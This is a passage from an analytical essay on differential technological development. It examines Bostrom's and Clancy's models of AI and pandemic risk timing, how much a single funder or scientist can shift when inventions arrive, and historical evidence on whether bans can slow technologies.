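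Nielsen doubts that many people still share Bostrom's 2002 view, and he objects to a different step. He points out that superintelligence makes the danger from nanotechnological weapons worse if it helps their makers more than it helps the defenders. But he has also been moving towards Bostrom's old view himself. He finds it increasingly plausible that developing superintelligence and using it for protection “may be absolutely essential”, a prospect he calls unsettling.

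This history is awkward for the principle because its author used the principle to reach one conclusion about perhaps the most important technology on his list, and many people who use it today reach the opposite one. A defender can reply that the advice from any sensible rule changes when people's beliefs about the facts change. That would be more reassuring if new measurements had changed those beliefs, but as far as the published models show, people have revised their estimates of N and R mainly by argument.

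Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he asks what would be best for people who are already alive. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, because it would cure ageing. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is roughly 40.

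He then assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. An early launch is better if research is very fast, because a short wait is enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves almost nothing. The longest worthwhile delays occur when research moves at an intermediate speed, though most are still under ten years. For many settings of the model, he suggests being “swift to harbor, slow to berth”, which means moving quickly to the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

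Much of this result comes from counting only existing people. About 170,000 of them die every day, and the model gives no weight to future generations who would never live if humanity became extinct. Beckstead's question was different, since it was about extinction alone. In a forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct stance, or the one he would endorse all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for AI accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

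### Clancy's model of faster science

Clancy's question affected his own job, because he ran Open Philanthropy's programme for making science more effective. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in an interview that a funder of this kind often cannot choose which discoveries to speed up. For example, a law making it easier for skilled scientists to immigrate helps all of science, including any research that might enable someone to engineer a pandemic.

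*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates the net effect by comparing a world where science continues with one where it stops for a year. In Clancy's preferred version, the pause eventually reduces technological growth from 1% to 0.75% for one year and sets back progress in life expectancy by about seven months. People feel these losses only after 74 years on average, because Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology in rich countries and another 54 for that technology to reach a typical person in the world.

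The benefit of the pause is a one-year delay to what Clancy calls the time of perils. In his model, this period starts around 2038, when small groups become able to design viruses deadlier than any found in nature. An engineered virus could spread around the world in weeks or months, so the danger from faster science arrives decades before most of its benefits.

Clancy's estimate of the danger comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which about 170 people made forecasts and debated them. Half were superforecasters, who had a good record of predicting near-term events, and half were specialists. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median specialist gave 10.25%, though only 14 of the specialists were experts in biosecurity. Clancy converted these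 and other answers into annual risks, which required many assumptions about when the danger would rise and how many people each pandemic would kill.

His preferred version gives these results:

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added annual risk of death in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Annual risk of extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of a dollar spent on science, ignoring extinction | 68 | 48 |
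| Value of the long-run future above which faster science does net harm | about 19,000 years | 95 years |

The third row compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Without a time of perils the figure would be 69, so engineered pandemics that fall short of extinction reduce the value of science by less than a third, even on the experts' forecasts. For faster science to do net harm through such pandemics, they would have to add about 0.13 percentage points to everyone's annual risk of death. That is more than three times the experts' figure, and would mean slightly more deaths each year than Covid-19 caused in 2021.

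Counting the risk of extinction changes the answer. The last row gives the value of the future in years of the present world population's wellbeing. Clancy's numbers imply that, on the experts' forecasts, the health and income gains from a year of science are worth about 8 days of that wellbeing, after discounting. Bringing the time of perils forward by a year also adds a 0.023% chance of losing the long-run future. If that future is worth 95 years, the expected loss is also about 8 days (0.023% of 95 years). On the superforecasters' numbers, the gains are worth about 11 days, and the future would have to be worth about 19,000 years for the expected loss to match them. A simpler model of health, in which the benefits of science last longer, raises the break-even values to about 470 years on the experts' forecasts and 91,000 years on the superforecasters'.

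Clancy thinks many people would expect civilisation to have more than a century of prosperity ahead if it avoids extinction. If they also accept the experts' forecasts, they should not want to speed up science. If they accept the superforecasters' forecasts instead, they would need to expect a much grander future to reject faster science. But someone who sees even a one-in-a-trillion chance that humanity will settle the galaxy could value the future that highly. Clancy also gives break-even discount rates for the distant future. On the experts' forecasts, faster science does net harm if the discount rate is below about 1.4% a year. On the superforecasters' forecasts, the rate must be below about 0.05%. The lowest long-run rate in the US government's 2023 guidance is 1.1%, which falls between the two.

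Clancy also discounts the nearer benefits, because he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer predict what science will do, most likely because of transformative AI. The discount does not reflect a belief that future people matter less. At 2% a year, benefits 74 years away count for about 22% of their full value, and at 5% they would count for about 2%. So people who expect transformative AI sooner than Clancy assumed should see a much weaker case for speeding up ordinary science, even if they agree with him about viruses.

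### Whose forecasts to believe

The experts' estimate of the extinction risk is more than 140 times the superforecasters', even after the two groups spent a long time exchanging arguments. Clancy gives three reasons for preferring the superforecasters' estimate. Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, and so perhaps understood the opposing arguments best, tended to give lower estimates of the risk. People who worried most about AI also gave higher probabilities to disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests a general pessimism. And in an earlier study, specialists' central estimates implied 2.75 biological attacks between 2013 and 2022, but there was apparently only one.

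None of these is decisive. People can predict what others will say without knowing more about viruses, and one small set of forecasts about attacks is weak evidence about extinction. Studies of how accurate military technology forecasts were don't help much either, since they scored predictions about the arrival of technologies. Waiting until 2030 will also settle little. The median superforecaster gave a 0.25% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity by then, and the median expert gave 1.22%. Both groups expect no such pandemic, so its absence would be almost no evidence against the experts' higher estimate.

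Clancy puts a 3 in 4 chance on the superforecasters being right. If the experts are right instead, he sees even odds that the dangerous biology is already known, in which case slowing science would no longer postpone the time of perils. He also sees even odds that faster science would reduce the extinction risk by shortening the time of perils. Researchers can respond quickly to a new threat, as they did in 2020, when about 5% of new academic papers after May were about Covid-19. He multiplies 1/4 by 1/2 by 1/2 to get about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

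Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance of a large enough loss could still outweigh everything else. He is reluctant to finish the calculation because he distrusts models this far from historical experience. The calculation would also need a number that he does not supply. His odds imply an equal 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely. The overall effect on extinction risk therefore depends on whether faster science would do more harm in the first case than good in the second.

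### Idle principle or research agenda

One reading of these models is that the principle gives no practical guidance. It favours whichever order of technologies lowers total risk, and the models show that careful people can't work out which order that is. Beckstead explains that Open Philanthropy generally presumed technological development to be good unless it found a strong reason to think otherwise. When a calculation is unclear, the decision rests on that presumption and the principle adds nothing. Clancy reaches similar advice through a longer argument. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate aims, mostly without worrying about how they interact, except in unusually dangerous areas such as gain-of-function research.

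The other reading is that the models help show which quantity to estimate next. In the simpler version of Clancy's model, using the experts' forecasts, science is worth 239 times the benchmark if the time of perils begins in 15 years and 227 times if it begins immediately. More precise forecasts of the starting date would therefore hardly affect the decision, while the extinction risk matters far more. A clear answer could also have changed grants. Clancy told 80,000 Hours that if faster science had turned out to be harmful, Open Philanthropy would not have tried to obstruct it, but could have moved money from improving science in general to selected fields, or to unrelated causes such as farm animal welfare.

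This second reading works better for missing numbers that researchers can at least look for evidence about, such as how quickly safety work reduces a particular danger, than for how much the distant future is worth. Experiments cannot determine that value, and the choice of it alone can reverse Clancy's result.

But a funder can sometimes decide without knowing whether a speed-up raises or lowers risk. Suppose N in Beckstead's model is equally likely to be 5 or 50. A lost year of research raises risk by 0.5 points if N is 5 and by 0.05 if N is 50. The average is 0.275, which is more than the 0.16 points gained by speeding up AI, even though the average N is well above 15, which on its own would seem to favour a speed-up. In this model, the benefit of a speed-up can never exceed 0.16 points a year, while the harm from lost research keeps growing as safety research becomes more effective. Someone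 who is very unsure about N, but accepts the rest of the model, should therefore lean against speeding up AI.

Clancy's model also gives a test for mixed projects. With a 2% chance each year of leaving the present era, the time of perils lasts about 50 years on average, so starting it a year earlier adds about 2% to the total exposure. A programme that speeds up science by a year reduces extinction risk only if it also cuts the annual danger by at least 2%. Clancy estimates that a year of average science cuts ordinary mortality risk by about 0.26%, so general acceleration would probably fail the test. A programme to detect and stop engineered viruses might pass, and its backers could at least argue about whether a 2% cut is realistic.

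Work that is purely protective mostly avoids the problem. In Beckstead's model, safety research that does not bring AI forward lowers total risk whether N is 10 or 20. However, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to launch AI at a higher risk than would be rational for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Presumably a technique that makes AI somewhat safer could lead such an actor to launch it sooner. A funder of safety research would need to consider who will use the results, but would not need to know the value of the next thousand years.

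## How far one funder or scientist can change the order of inventions

A funder who correctly identifies a protective technology may still be unable to make it arrive sooner. According to premise 2 of the emptiness charge, this is usually true.

Leverage is the amount of time by which an actor's choice shifts a technology's arrival. A grant that brings a vaccine forward from 2045 to 2044 has a leverage of one year. High replaceability reduces leverage. If a scientist builds a sewage sensor in 2030 and a rival would otherwise have built it in 2031, her leverage is one year, however good the sensor is. Leverage can also be low when nobody would replace the actor, if the work is only a small part of what the technology needs.

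### A simple estimate

Suppose a technology arrives once total spending on it reaches some threshold. If a new kind of sensor needs $100 million and funders spend $20 million a year on it, it arrives in five years. If a foundation adds $10 million, the other funders need to spend only $90 million, which takes four and a half years, so the sensor arrives six months earlier.

If other funders are spending s a year just before a technology is completed, an extra sum x makes it arrive about x/s years earlier, because that is how long they would have taken to spend x themselves. The total cost doesn't affect the result, so $10 million saves six months at $20 million a year whether the sensor costs $100 million or $1 billion. If annual spending is $10 billion, the same gift saves a thousandth of a year, or about nine hours. Likewise, a funder who withdraws $10 million from a risky technology on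 which others spend $10 billion a year delays it by about nine hours.

How much time extra funding saves depends on annual spending when the technology is completed, which may be far higher than today's. Suppose funders spend $20 million this year and 10% more each year after that. An extra $10 million would then save about ten weeks for a technology that arrives in ten years, but only about four days for one that arrives in forty. In *Differential technological development*, Beckstead similarly thinks the same series of important papers might speed up advanced AI by much more if it is about 20 years away than if it is more than 100 years away.

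Assume as before that each unprotected year carries a 1% chance that someone releases a pandemic virus. Having the sensor six months earlier then lowers the risk by about 0.5 percentage points, and having it nine hours earlier lowers it by about 0.001. Speeding up the sensor prevents nothing if it would have been ready before the danger arrived anyway. But even if the sensor comes thirty years too late, having it six months earlier still shortens the dangerous period, provided nobody has released a virus by then.

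### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that money is the only input, but a vaccine trial that has to follow volunteers for a year takes a year however much is spent. Early funding may also produce more progress than later funding, although the formula counts them equally. Sandberg notes that the first investigations of a new area often produce large gains in knowledge, while later researchers must work harder for each new result. Some technologies, however, need a lot of investment before they improve much.

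Early spending on a technology such as solar panels can have lasting effects. Sandberg reports that the price of panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled, and cheaper panels attracted more buyers. If this process makes the total grow by 25% a year, a funder who buys extra panels equal to 10% of all those shipped so far brings later growth forward by about five months. A funder can afford this when the industry has made a few thousand panels, but almost no one can once it has made billions.

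An actor with enough money can greatly change when a technology arrives. Sandberg thinks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the Moon landing forward by a decade or more. But he calls them bad examples, because each used a noticeable part of a superpower's budget and an arms race drove both.

An actor can also have more influence than its spending would suggest if it holds something others cannot easily copy. Nielsen mentions ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips. People in the industry told him its advantage is surprisingly hard to replicate, and he thinks rivals might need well over a decade to match it. The same people gave him different explanations of how ASML got this position, so a funder would have trouble creating such an advantage on purpose.

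The second assumption is that nobody else reacts. If other funders withdraw 60 cents for every dollar the foundation adds, its $10 million grant adds only $4 million to the field and saves about two and a half months instead of six. If the grant convinces others that the field is worth backing, it saves more than six months. When a funder is trying to delay a profitable technology, other people's reactions probably shorten the delay, because an investor can buy the share that the funder gave up.

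### Would somebody else have invented it?

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray reached the patent office. Brian Potter describes this in an essay excerpted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), and adds that Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent light bulbs in 1880. Persuading Bell to give up would have delayed the telephone very little.

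The law professor Mark Lemley thinks such cases are a serious problem for patent theory. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, he argues that if patents are supposed to encourage only inventions that others in the field could not have made, the United States should issue very few, and surely not 200,000 a year.

Sociologists have long collected these coincidences, and in 1922 Ogburn and Thomas listed nearly 150. But Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that a list of examples shows only that several people can have the same idea. To find out how often that happens, researchers have to start from a whole population of ideas, including those that only one person had.

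Clancy reviews several attempts to measure how often researchers are beaten to a result. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that someone else had published their result first at some point in their careers. Only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. If those projects were on average half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%.

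Hill and Stein (2020) had better data, from biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists normally deposit their finished model in a shared database, which keeps it confidential until they publish. Hill and Stein could use these deposits to see when two teams had been working on the same protein, without relying on anyone's memory, and found this for 2.9% of proteins. Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for new technical terms in articles on evolutionary medicine. Of the 3,488 terms that later articles reused, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the 5.6% figure is too high, because papers that introduced the same term may share an author.

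The figure for patents is far lower. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, so the patent office had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every one involved two people independently inventing the same thing at about the same time, they would amount to only about 0.02% of the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

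To estimate replaceability from coincidences, Clancy supposes that an idea takes a year to develop and that somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it in that time. If the first scientist gives up and the chance stays the same every year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have published the idea 20 years later. Premise 2 would then be wrong about most ideas, since the scientist's decision to give up could easily delay an idea by decades.

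There is also historical evidence that ideas can go undiscovered for a long time. When the First World War cut scientists off from their colleagues in enemy countries, citations to work from the other side fell by 85% and the two sides' research topics became less similar. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Sandberg calls technologies that are known but long left undeveloped "sleeping beauties", and gives long-distance semaphore systems as an example.

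However, most ideas matter very little, and the important ones attract more rivals. Hill and Stein used information available before work began on each protein structure to predict how many citations it would get. The more promising a protein looked, the more teams studied it, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance of someone else publishing an important idea might be 10%. The chance that nobody else publishes it within 20 years would then be only 12%. Others would publish half of such ideas within about seven years, compared with about 27 years if the yearly chance were 2.5%.

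These counts probably also make technologies look less replaceable than they are. Hill and Stein counted teams working on closely related proteins, but city officials who want to detect viruses do not care which protein a sensor uses. Three companies might build three different DNA printers without claiming the same invention, and any one of the printers would make DNA easier to print. The order of inventions depends on when people can first do something, by any method. People can also drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it, and then a survey of patents or papers will not show that more than one group was working on it.

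Clancy concludes that discoveries are least assured when their importance becomes clear only afterwards. This makes the principle hard to apply, because a funder needs to see a technology's importance in advance, and if the funder can see it, others may already be racing to develop it. The first two conditions of guidance are then hard to meet together. But biologists looking for citations and companies looking for customers may ignore a technology whose main value is to prevent an unlikely disaster. A funder who cares about catastrophes can see the importance of such a technology long before many others start working on it.

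### Moving scientists to another subject

Finding such a technology is of little use if nobody will work on it, and most of the scientists who could are busy with something else. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to make scientists change direction. He studied calls for applications in which the NIH set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. He measured how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic and recorded who applied. He inferred from these choices how much money made up for a poor match.

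Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimates that changing a scientist's work by 30% costs roughly $4 million. Changes of this size are common in his data, but $4 million is much more than the NIH pays under any of its usual types of grant. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that a change of one standard deviation, which Myers called qualitatively small, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

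Similarity to past work mattered far more than money in scientists' decisions to apply for funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but who had different chances of winning because of the NIH's budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four or five years. A one-off grant may therefore be enough to finish a nearly ready sensor, but it will not keep a field going for the twenty years a broad vaccine might take.

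If it costs $4 million to get one scientist to change their work by 30%, a $10 million programme could do this for two or three scientists. Sandberg is more optimistic, and writes that academic research follows funding readily, “perhaps too readily”. The two views are easier to reconcile if much of the movement comes from students and new researchers, who have less specialised knowledge to abandon, though Myers's estimates do not test this. A funder can also save money by looking for people whose work is already close to the protective technology.

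Myers finds that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because the scientists who apply for them are more productive, so he does not conclude that governments should stop asking for particular research. He also notes that almost no major funder pays scientists just to change their laboratory's focus, although nearly all want scientists to work on new priorities. A funder of protective technology could pay for a year of retraining and new equipment without expecting any papers in return.

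The difficulty of changing subjects also makes scientists harder to replace, which premise 2 overlooks. If a small team developing sewage sensors loses its funding, specialists in other subjects are unlikely to take its place the next year. But when a funder stops supporting a risky line of research, the scientists have a strong reason to look for another funder before they look for another subject.

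### When a leading scientist dies

Researchers cannot remove scientists from a field at random to see who replaces them, but some deaths approximate that experiment. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) identified 452 scientists, from a group of 12,935 leading academic life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61.

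For each of these scientists, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers on which he or she was the senior author in the last five years of life. They then used a computer program to find articles with similar content by any author, which gave 3,076 small subfields that had lost a leading scientist. They compared these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive, and left out the leading scientists' own papers.

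After the death, the scientist's former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than the comparison would predict, while people who had never written with the scientist published 8.6% more. The co-authors had accounted for only about 11% of papers beforehand, so a modest increase among everyone else could offset their decline. Total papers rose by an estimated 5.2%, but this estimate is imprecise and the true change could be close to zero. NIH grants followed a similar pattern. The co-authors' decline and the outsiders' increase both grew over time, and by five years after the death the increase had fully offset the decline in papers.

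Judged by the number of papers, then, even a leading scientist looks fairly replaceable. That number leaves out the papers the dead scientist would have written, so the loss to the subfield is somewhat larger than the totals suggest. The newcomers also took years to fill the gap, and a few years can matter when a technology has to arrive before a danger.

After a star scientist died, the direction of research in the field changed much more than its quantity. Most of the new contributors came from other fields and drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Newcomers apparently did not want to challenge a famous scientist in his or her field. Fewer outsiders entered after the death where the star's former collaborators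 could control money or publication.

One person can therefore affect which questions researchers in a subfield study. This is good evidence against the strongest version of premise 2, although papers are only an indirect guide to when a working technology will exist. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, for example to particle physics, where a few huge teams do most of the work.

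The result is less encouraging for a leading scientist who wants to slow risky research by leaving the field. If a resignation has the same effect as a death, the field will lose some work from the scientist's collaborators but attract outsiders with new and influential ideas, and it might advance faster. A scientist who stays and steers the field towards safer questions may have more influence than one who leaves, though no scientist in the study was trying to do either.

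### Where others do not pay

Funders can accept most of this evidence and still reply that they have high leverage where people neglect protective work. The simple estimate supports them, since it implies that a grant is 500 times as effective at changing an invention's date in a field that spends $20 million a year as in one that spends $10 billion. Sandberg likewise expects people to have the most success speeding up technologies that are simple, little studied or built on something that already exists, and he says being unglamorous is often a good sign.

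But a field may receive little money because the problem is too hard, or because people have tried and failed. The formula does not distinguish such a field from an overlooked one. If no amount of money would produce a vaccine against every possible virus, a funder cannot bring one about, however little others are spending on it. A funder therefore needs a reason why others would ignore something that works.

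Nielsen offers a reason, which he calls the safety loop. When a dangerous product quickly and obviously harms the people who buy it, customers avoid it and manufacturers have to improve. His main example is the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer jets.

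The loop fails when buyers do not bear the harm. It also works poorly when the harm takes decades to appear, is hard to measure, or is spread thinly over many people. Economists often describe all these cases as externalities, meaning harms to people outside a transaction. Nielsen thinks this simplifies too much, since markets can also fail to correct a harm because nobody can see or measure it.

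The market for refrigerators supplied protection against one danger but not another. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is poisonous, and manufacturers replaced it with CFCs, which were much safer for owners. Nielsen counts this as a case where the market worked well. But CFCs later damaged the ozone layer, which customers couldn't notice in their kitchens, and governments had to deal with that.

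A funder can use the loop to decide where to look, by asking who would suffer from a danger, how soon, and whether they would know what had caused it. Car buyers already want better crash protection, so carmakers would probably develop most of it anyway, and a grant would bring it forward very little. A grant could make more difference to screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The customer who orders the DNA gains nothing from the check and may have to wait longer, while the people it protects are strangers who will never know it worked. Sewage sensors are similar, because a city that detects a new virus early protects many people who paid nothing towards the sensors.

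The test can also count against funding a good protective technology, such as encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The NSA and Google are already working on it, and they have far more money than most foundations and secrets of their own to protect. A funder would probably have little effect unless it found a neglected part of the problem, such as helping small hospitals change their systems.

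Passing the test is not enough to justify a grant. Governments have often found other ways to control dangers that markets ignore, as they did with acid rain and the ozone hole, so a funder also has to check what governments are already doing. The safety loop depends on learning from accidents, so if the first accident could start a pandemic, a funder might have to pay for protection beforehand, even if customers would demand it afterwards.

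Premise 2 is therefore roughly right about funders who want to change when a profitable technology is developed, if others are spending billions on it. It is wrong about protective technologies that few people fund and that a modest amount of work could finish. There are probably far fewer of these than technologies worth worrying about, but a funder needs only enough of them to use up its budget.

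### One willing funder

AppliedDivinityStudies worried that the principle depends heavily on global coordination. This is true of restraint, which fails if even one actor makes the wrong choice. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that 20 well-meaning laboratories could each publish the design of a dangerous virus, and that each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication would do more good than harm. There is a 64% chance that at least one will publish. With 100 laboratories, the chance is over 99%.

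Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective work. If 20 foundations each have a 5% chance of seeing the value of an unusual sensor, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fund it, and the project can begin even if the other 19 think it is a waste of money. He adds that evaluators who think differently are therefore valuable. If all 20 foundations use the same adviser, they will probably all make the same mistake, and the chance falls back towards 5%.

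A funder who can start a project may not be able to finish it. A single foundation can pay for a prototype sensor, for example, but may be unable to install one in every large city. In the simple estimate, a field that needs $1 billion and spends $20 million a year will take 50 years. A funder who adds $10 million reduces this to 49.5 years. To cut it to 25 years, the funder would have to contribute $500 million, half the cost.

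Having many possible funders also reduces how much each one can change. If the other 19 foundations each have a 5% chance of funding the sensor, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them would fund it anyway. The twentieth foundation's grant therefore makes a difference only 38% of the time, so a programme officer deciding how to spend next year's budget has reason to ask the other foundations about their plans first.

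The freedom to act alone is useful only if the actor has judged the technology correctly. Supporters of gain-of-function research also believe they are protecting the world from pandemics, and a single funder can start that work too. If the work is harmful, one funder's mistake is enough to cause the harm, even if others declined to fund it. Projects that need only one funder are therefore safest when the technology protects people directly and cannot easily make an attack worse, such as a sensor that checks sewage for pathogens.

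### Relative timing at Open Philanthropy

In 2015, Beckstead explained how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) meant to use differential technological development. It was looking at individual areas of science and technology to learn which might be especially promising to speed up and which might create additional risks. He expected the answers to inform its priorities in scientific research and, “to a lesser extent”, its work on global catastrophic risks.

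The order makes sense for an organisation that had already decided to reduce catastrophic risks, even though a funder would look for protective technologies in its work on those risks. It needed a theory of timing to find out whether its science grants might be making pandemics or dangerous AI more likely, but it could justify grants for preventing pandemics without one.

Beckstead also thought the organisation's ability to predict such effects was very limited. He studied relative timing to find out whether any consideration was strong enough to override its presumption in favour of progress and change its priorities. Clancy's model of faster science had much the same purpose. Both funders used the principle mainly to look for reasons against speeding up progress.

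These stated reasons only weakly support the claim that large funders choose protective work because of its timing, because an ordinary cost-effectiveness calculation also favours a problem that could kill many people, that few others fund, and where more money would help.

A funder's decision could depend on timing. Suppose a foundation expects that small groups will be able to build a pandemic virus in 2040. It can pay for a simple sensor that will be ready in 2035 or a much better one that will be ready in 2050, and in an average year the better one would save more lives from ordinary disease. If the foundation chooses the simple sensor because the better one would arrive ten years after the danger begins, the expected date of the danger has changed the grant. For anyone to check whether the foundation chose well, its programme officers would have to write down that date and how sure they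 are of it.

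## Whether a technology can be slowed down

The principle calls for finding protective work to speed up and for holding risky technologies back. Premise 3 of the emptiness charge is that deliberate attempts to hold them back rarely succeed.

People use "slowing" to mean at least four things. A ban makes it illegal to develop or use a technology within the jurisdiction of the country that passes it. Withholding funding leaves the work legal but forces scientists to find money elsewhere. Secrecy keeps others from learning about an invention and building on it, but doesn't delay the first inventor. A developer can also choose to pause its own work, but this binds nobody else and the developer can end it at any time.

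With any of them, only part of the delay improves the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose, as before, that small groups will be able to build a pandemic virus in 2040 and that a vaccine will come in 2045. If a restriction on virus research delays the danger by three years and the vaccine by one, the gap shrinks from five years to three. If it delays both by three years, the gap is still five years but starts later. If vaccine designers obey the restriction while people who want weapons ignore it, the gap grows.

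### Bostrom and von Neumann on why bans fail

Bostrom warned in 2002 that probably nobody can prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential. In the passage, which Nielsen quotes in full, he had in mind a world with many independent powers and little surveillance, and technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories. Even under those conditions, he claimed only that it would be “exceedingly difficult to make a ban 100% watertight”. A ban that held for ten years before somebody evaded it would be consistent with the passage.

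The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the atomic bomb, made a broader claim in his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which Clancy discusses. He thought the branches of technology, and the sciences under them, were so intertwined that in the long run nobody could hold back one without stopping them all. He also thought useful and harmful techniques lay too close together for anyone ever to “separate the lions from the lambs”. His evidence was that every attempt to keep secret military science apart from open science had worked only for a while, “perhaps half a decade”. He expected any division of a field into useful and harmful subjects to break down within ten years, and he found it hard to imagine an industrial civilisation successfully banning invention.

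Five years is a long time, though. In the vaccine example, delaying only the virus by that much would close the gap. Clancy similarly replies that if AI might soon transform the world, several years of technologies arriving in a better order could be very valuable, and von Neumann seems to have thought several years feasible. Clancy adds that a funder can get some of this benefit without obstructing science, by putting its effort into goals other than making science faster.

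The remark about lions and lambs is more damaging. If the same experiments lead to both the vaccine and the weapon, restricting them delays both and leaves the lead time unchanged. Whether they do must depend on the field and on how finely the people writing the restriction can divide it.

### Imperfect locks

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

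The vaccine example shows that even an imperfect ban can greatly reduce risk. Without any restriction, a 1% chance of a release in each of five unprotected years adds up to about 4.9%. If a ban deters only four out of every five groups that would have tried, the yearly chance falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a release before the vaccine arrives falls to about 1%. The reduction is just as large if a single release would be fatal, as with Bostrom's nanobots.

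If no vaccine ever comes, the same ban seems much less useful. The chance that somebody has released the virus reaches 63% after one century without the ban and after five centuries with it. So a leaky ban helps most when people use the extra time to build protection.

Nielsen also questions what "large commercial potential" means. He suggests, as a plausible example, that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed certain kinds of nuclear technology. In his example, opponents made development so expensive that companies did not pursue it, even without a direct ban. If this means the technologies had little commercial potential, then commercial potential depends partly on public opinion and rules, which people who want to slow a technology can try to change.

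The nuclear case also suggests that people can succeed in slowing a technology but be wrong about whether it was the dangerous one. Nielsen leaves open whether the delay was good for humanity, and the thousands of deaths that Parson attributes to American coal power in a single year suggest that it may not have been.

### Sandberg's catalogue of restrictions

Sandberg reviews nearly twenty attempts to restrict a technology. Many failed, often because an established industry was trying to keep out a competitor. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it. The American music and film industries backed bills against the phonograph and the video recorder, and got at most a tax on blank tapes and discs. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code crosses borders too easily for this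 to work.

The attempt to ban recreational drugs may be the most instructive failure. After decades of worldwide effort, production and use remain common, and criminals have invented new substances that the law did not yet cover. The bans had their strongest effect on people who obeyed them, including scientists. Research on the drugs shrank drastically, and research on psychedelics has only recently begun to recover. Sandberg concludes that research and commerce are more sensitive to bans than the technologies themselves, because scientists usually work in the open and want grants and prestige, and companies are afraid of lawsuits. Bans are therefore more useful for slowing a technology that only large, respectable laboratories can develop, but they can do harm if criminals can develop a weapon and respectable laboratories would have developed the defence.

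Other restrictions have held fairly well. A 1977 convention bans the use of large-scale weather changes as a weapon. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle, and interest in them seems low. Chemical weapons would probably be far more widespread without the treaty against them and the organisation that enforces it. The European Union has strongly limited genetically modified crops. In 2006 the United States kept its online gambling market from growing by stopping banks and card companies from processing the payments. Sandberg is more doubtful about two often-cited examples, imperial China's bans on overseas trade and the Ottoman ban on printing, because historians dispute how long they lasted and what effect they had.

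From these cases he derives three conditions under which a ban can work: the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious; few people want it; and decisions and enforcement are centralized. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to get it, and when many regulators or developers are involved.

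There is some reason to doubt the second condition. Sandberg himself thinks the restrictions on human cloning have succeeded simply because demand is very low. Military weather control was limited and unreliable when governments gave it up. A ban on something that hardly anyone wants, or that does not work, will look successful without having delayed anything, so these cases are weak evidence of whether people can slow a technology that others are eager to have.

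Nuclear weapons are a much better test, because many governments have had reasons to want them. The general principles could not be kept secret. But building a bomb takes rare materials and difficult engineering, which made it practical to restrict the materials, processes and key components, and powerful states put political pressure on other states. None of this relied on low demand or a single authority, so apparently one condition can be enough if it is strong.

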